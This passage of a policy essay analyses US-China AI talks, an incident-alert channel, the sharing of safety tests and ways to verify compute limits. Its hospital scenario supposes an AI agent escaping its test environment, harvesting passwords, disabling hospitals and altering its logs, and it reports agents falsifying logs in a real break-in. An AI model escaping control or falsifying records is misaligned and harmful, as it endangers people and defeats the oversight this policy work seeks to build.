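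Others doubt that much more will follow. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to hold these talks because he is confident that America is ahead. In that case, Trump might lose interest if Chinese models caught up, at a time when both countries would have more powerful systems to worry about.

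The companies had asked for more than the governments agreed to. On 23 September, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and finally build a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed to a bilateral alert system but left out the ban and the verification. Alerts are the easiest of the three to accept because a government can share them without giving up any capability or admitting inspectors.

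Chinese observers were positive about the meetings but cautious about American motives. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said after Shenzhen that the presidents had already reached their understandings and that working teams should now put them into practice. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. What Bessent said in his interview about the military agreement fits that view. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

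### How the four explanations fare

The talks are evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders stayed away because they see AI only as an industrial tool. Beijing agreed in writing that AI carries risks worth discussing with its main rival and that incidents are likely enough to need a communication channel, even though many of its advisers still doubted that AGI was near. However, Chinese officials presented AI as one of the results of a trade negotiation, and the foreign ministry placed it near the end of its list of outcomes, so the talks do not show that catastrophic risk has become a priority.

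The AI race best explains what the two governments agreed to. Neither government reported that the presidents had accepted a limit on what their companies may build or how fast. The presidents agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

The talks give some support to China's complaint that others write the rules without it. China took part as one of two equals and insisted on the words "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". But the incident channel was an American idea, and Beijing accepted it within five days. Chinese officials can evidently endorse a proposal that others drafted if they have a say in the final text and give up little by agreeing. This makes it harder to explain their refusals at the Seoul meetings in 2024 solely by who drafted the texts.

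Beijing agreed to the channel without any announced relief on advanced chips, which weakens the strongest form of the claim that it uses safety talks to win concessions. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy, and that they were ordering few of them. A weaker form of the claim is still possible, because the same officials were also negotiating tariff cuts and a longer truce, and outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing accepted the AI agreement partly in return for those. The channel, like the nuclear statement, also requires China to give up very little.

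## What the two governments could agree without trusting each other

Two governments that distrust each other can make an agreement if each would want to keep it anyway, or if each could catch the other breaking it. The September agreement on an incident channel relies on the first condition. A limit on AI development would have to meet the second, and the other proposals fall somewhere between the two. Most of these proposals come from Americans. A Tsinghua CISS commentary criticizes Beijing for not publicly setting out its aims for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape much of the agenda.

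### An accident at a hospital

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other better. It doesn't limit either country's AI and has no means of enforcement.

Suppose an unreleased agent escapes its test environment at an American laboratory and, while searching for passwords, shuts down the computers of a group of hospitals in Chengdu. It is 2 a.m. on Tuesday there and 1 p.m. on Monday in Washington.

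The hospitals' technicians notice the attack first. They can see that the traffic came from an American data center, but they can't tell that nobody ordered the attack. The evidence for that is in the laboratory's logs, which its engineers may not have read and the agent may have altered. According to VOA, OpenAI's agents falsified logs during the Hugging Face break-in. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for some dangers nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. In this case, the evidence of the cause and the evidence of the harm are also in rival countries.

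If the engineers discover the escape at 9 a.m. Washington time on Tuesday, 20 hours after it happened, they then have to decide whether to tell the government. Federal oversight is largely voluntary, and some recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported themselves, according to Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. State laws go further. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. A company that took all 72 hours would file its report almost four days after the hospitals lost their computers, and the report would go to state officials, who have no direct channel to Beijing.

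California's law also has gaps. Gomez and colleagues point out that most of its triggers require confirmed harm, which an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to see. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so the falsified logs might matter more under the law than any harm to the hospitals.

Once federal officials know, they must decide whether this is an "incident". Elmgren and Koh would define one as a single event in which the failure, hijacking or misuse of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The danger to life is clear here, but an official who would rather not call Beijing could dispute that the response needs to be large-scale. Paul Triolo, speaking to VOA, suggested a lower threshold, under which an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would count. The escape would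 have met that threshold before the hospitals' computers failed, but so would many harmless intrusions.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a short list of events that officials must escalate at once, whatever the harm so far, just as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. The list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. When they applied their full set of criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so even careful drafting leaves cases that people will dispute.

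One government would then have to contact the other. The existing military line requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. A better model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington set up under a 1987 agreement with Moscow. It exchanges short, formatted messages at any hour. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which runs that center, could host the American end of an AI channel with help from CAISI. Someone from CAISI could explain how the agent got in, which accounts it used and how to lock it out, which a diplomat alone could not do. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the CAC.

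Al-Sayed sees a limit to the nuclear comparison. The governments that used the center reported on their own missiles, whereas a company holds the facts about an AI accident. If the company doesn't disclose them, the two governments may have nothing to report to each other, even if both are willing and the line between them works perfectly.

Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message, because a real attacker could also call and claim the attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche wrote, according to The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government would convince the other. Details that the hospitals can check would help. The explanation becomes more credible, though not certain, if the agent used the accounts the Americans name and the traffic stops when the laboratory says it has shut the agent down. A useful reply would list any other Chinese systems that have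 failed, since the laboratory can't see them. But if nobody at the Foreign Ministry understands the technical message, it may wait there until morning while the agent's other copies keep running. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the two governments have not said publicly what should follow an alert.

If a Chinese AI agent disabled American hospitals, the weak point would instead be reporting from the developer to Beijing. GCSP says Chinese rules already require rapid reporting of serious incidents, and the CAC can compel companies to obey. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) was still proposing dedicated channels between frontier developers and the authorities. A company that fears for its reputation may also tell Beijing late or not at all.

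Both countries gain from the channel, because the victim can repair its systems sooner and is less likely to retaliate by mistake. But each call reveals something about an unreleased model and a laboratory's failings. Neither government can easily tell whether the other is complying, because a missing call goes unnoticed unless the accident comes to light some other way. Practice would help. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies, and Xiao Qian has proposed joint or parallel exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Elmgren and Koh would open the line before either country has good domestic reporting, because waiting for it could take too long. That is reasonable, but the hospital example suggests that companies should soon be required to report accidents.

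### Comparing safety tests

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reports from continuous sharing of safety knowledge. The exchange of model-testing methods that Bessent hopes for is continuous sharing, and it would require more of both sides than an alert does.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own AI safer because its own security required it, whatever the other did. They would meet to compare the dangers they had found and how they test for them. They would make no promises, so neither could cheat. American officials could share their country's longer experience of frontier safety research. Chinese officials could explain how they built a system of registration, testing and technical standards without, in Sheehan's view,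 dramatically slowing China's AI industry.

The same self-interest explains why he would share a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. An accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans, while a 2% gain would hardly change the race. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a way to measure "25% safer". A 2% average gain could also come entirely from getting better at designing pathogens, which would be far more worrying than a slight improvement at everything.

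Tests can be riskier to share than safeguards. To find out whether a model can design a new pathogen, testers need hard questions and a way to recognize good answers, and a developer who has both can train a model to score higher. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability is sometimes close to building it, and suggests that officials discuss broader approaches when the details are too dangerous to share. They could say how long they test, who takes part and what result would delay a release, without sharing the questions.

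Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the American benchmark for deciding which models need a government review of their cyber abilities is classified, so some details are already off limits. The briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be an easier place to start, since neither country wants dangerous knowledge in these fields to spread. There is a precedent inside the United States, where the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 and helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers can learn the method behind the filter through an industry group.

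Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for the talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial AI safety dialogues. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, misuse by non-state actors also ranked high, as did biological and other unconventional weapons. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. But the former officials have watched earlier talks with China fail, so their pessimism deserves some weight.

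Each side could check some of what the other told it, but the Americans could check more. They can download Chinese open-weight models and test them, as CAISI has done, while Chinese testers can't download the leading American models. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for sensitive technology. An exchange of methods could break down over that misunderstanding even if both delegations were sincere.

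### From shared definitions to pacing

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and proposed five deliverables:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to justify pacing.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each side uses testing and restrictions to pace development.
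4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and on talks about pacing.

The governments agreed to the phone line and to a regular dialogue that could host the working group. They have published nothing that matches the other three.

Defining a threat would at first require little of either government and reveal little. It would also give both a way to keep arguments about chips from taking over every conversation about safety. The think tank, which took the phrase "genuine security threat" from the CCTV post, advises starting with a narrow definition. But if Beijing agreed that a certain ability was a genuine threat, letting a company release an open-weight model with that ability would be awkward, and Washington would face the same problem with its own laboratories. Either government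 might therefore prefer to keep the definition vague.

Military terms raise the same difficulty. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Such a promise would lower the risk of an accidental war, but outsiders who saw an attack could not tell whether a person or a program had started it.

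The Center for American Progress thinks Americans might gain from publishing alignment research even if China published none, because Chinese developers could build the results into open-weight models people use worldwide. It argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage. That is doubtful, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Each government could count the papers the other side published but would not know what the other side's companies had held back.

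The working group would include officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations. It would explore a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Neither government has agreed to a text that goes this far.

The two governments could also notify each other of large training runs. Ruhl proposed this in 2024, modeled on a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warned each other of planned missile launches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such notices among the early measures that would prepare for a treaty. A leap in the other's AI would be less likely to surprise either government, but each would reveal roughly when its companies' next models would arrive. Neither could tell whether the other had failed to report a run unless it knew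 what the other's data centers were doing.

### Checking a limit on development

To verify a limit, a government needs something to count, and most proposals use computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the parties can set a threshold as either a total number of calculations or a speed, and must then show that nobody is using chips above that threshold to break the agreement.

Suppose the two governments agree to limit each training run to 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 289 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 29. So an inspector who had counted every chip would still need to know how long the chips had worked on one model, and whether they were training it or answering customers' questions.

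*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting chips with a registry of chip production and cameras in data centers, which inspectors would probably install themselves, to confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring rivals to agree on a processor they both trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but they would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

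Developers could also get around a limit on computing power by finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways for a government to verify limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Scher warns that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Search warrants would also require trust between the two governments, because each would have to enforce them against its own laboratories.

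Mild forms of pacing are not necessarily easier to check than strict ones. For example, Amodei has suggested that companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. This rule would govern how employees use a model they already have, so a camera pointed at the chips would not show whether they were following it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges hardware checks feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". That judgment covers only the engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears, and Washington would also worry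 about Chinese espionage. For these reasons, the paper expects an inspection agency made up of American allies to be more likely than one that includes China. An agency without China could not give Washington the assurance about Beijing that Washington says it lacks.

*How to Catch a GPU* also includes export controls among its enforcement tools. They would be a poor tool here because Beijing already sees them as containment and Chinese companies are making more of their own chips.

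### No agency that can both test and negotiate

Even the modest proposals need people who understand the models and can speak for their governments. Asia Society finds that neither country has an agency that does both. The table shows how each country divides the work.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Some members of CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
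| Deciding on releases | No settled owner | The CAC, which looks mainly at content |
| Intelligence and cyber threats | The National Security Agency and others | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI knows more about frontier models than any other part of the US government, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. China's Foreign Ministry can negotiate but lacks the rank to direct the CAC, the planners or the security services. CnAISDA is only a network, so a CAISI scientist who wanted to compare results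 with a Chinese counterpart would have no obvious office to contact.

Political will alone is not enough to sustain talks. Asia Society says the Geneva channel ended mainly because it was staffed by general diplomats and White House officials, with no institution behind them to carry on the work when the administration changed.

Proposals differ on who should attend. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies. They mention a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, and want Washington to send someone of equal rank along with its experts. Asia Society would include the Energy Department if the talks reach nuclear or biological risks, but would at first leave out the National Security Agency because it is an intelligence service. Asia Society would also treat Zeng Yi's attendance as a clue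 to how Beijing intends to approach the dialogue. Kimmel would first ask companies and researchers for public comments, as Washington did for the Board of Trade.

They also disagree about whether the military should be involved. Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run the incident channel, because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. Jiang wants a military hotline, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Godek and Elmgren propose a compromise in which a coordinating group oversees separate technical, industry and cybersecurity groups, and existing military channels are adapted to AI. This would cover more kinds of accident, but someone would have to decide in the first few minutes of an incident which channel to use.

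### Small steps or large ones

MacCarthy and Schonander want only a regular exchange of technical practices, without even aiming for shared norms. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit". Even McGuire, who would eventually like limits on Chinese AI and milder ones on American AI, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on.

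Kimmel criticizes a more ambitious scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. Beijing might see such a deal as a covert way to contain China. Kimmel notes that China appears to be building up its nuclear arsenal toward parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and it may treat AI the same way.

The ambitious camp's best reply is that AI may advance faster than governments can negotiate. Asia Society expects that even a loose set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency took 13 years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. China is only months behind the United States, and the models that worry officials today did not exist a year ago. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient",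 in which case the governments would have to adapt quickly.

Those who favor modest steps are probably right about what Trump and Xi would sign now. But small steps do not automatically lead to large ones, because neither government would learn from years of prompt, honest calls about accidents how to find a hidden data center or tell a training run from ordinary use. Scientists in both countries could work on those problems now, for example by testing recording equipment on computing clusters in their own countries, without committing either government to a limit. If an accident later persuaded both governments to accept a limit, they would not have to start by inventing a way to check it.
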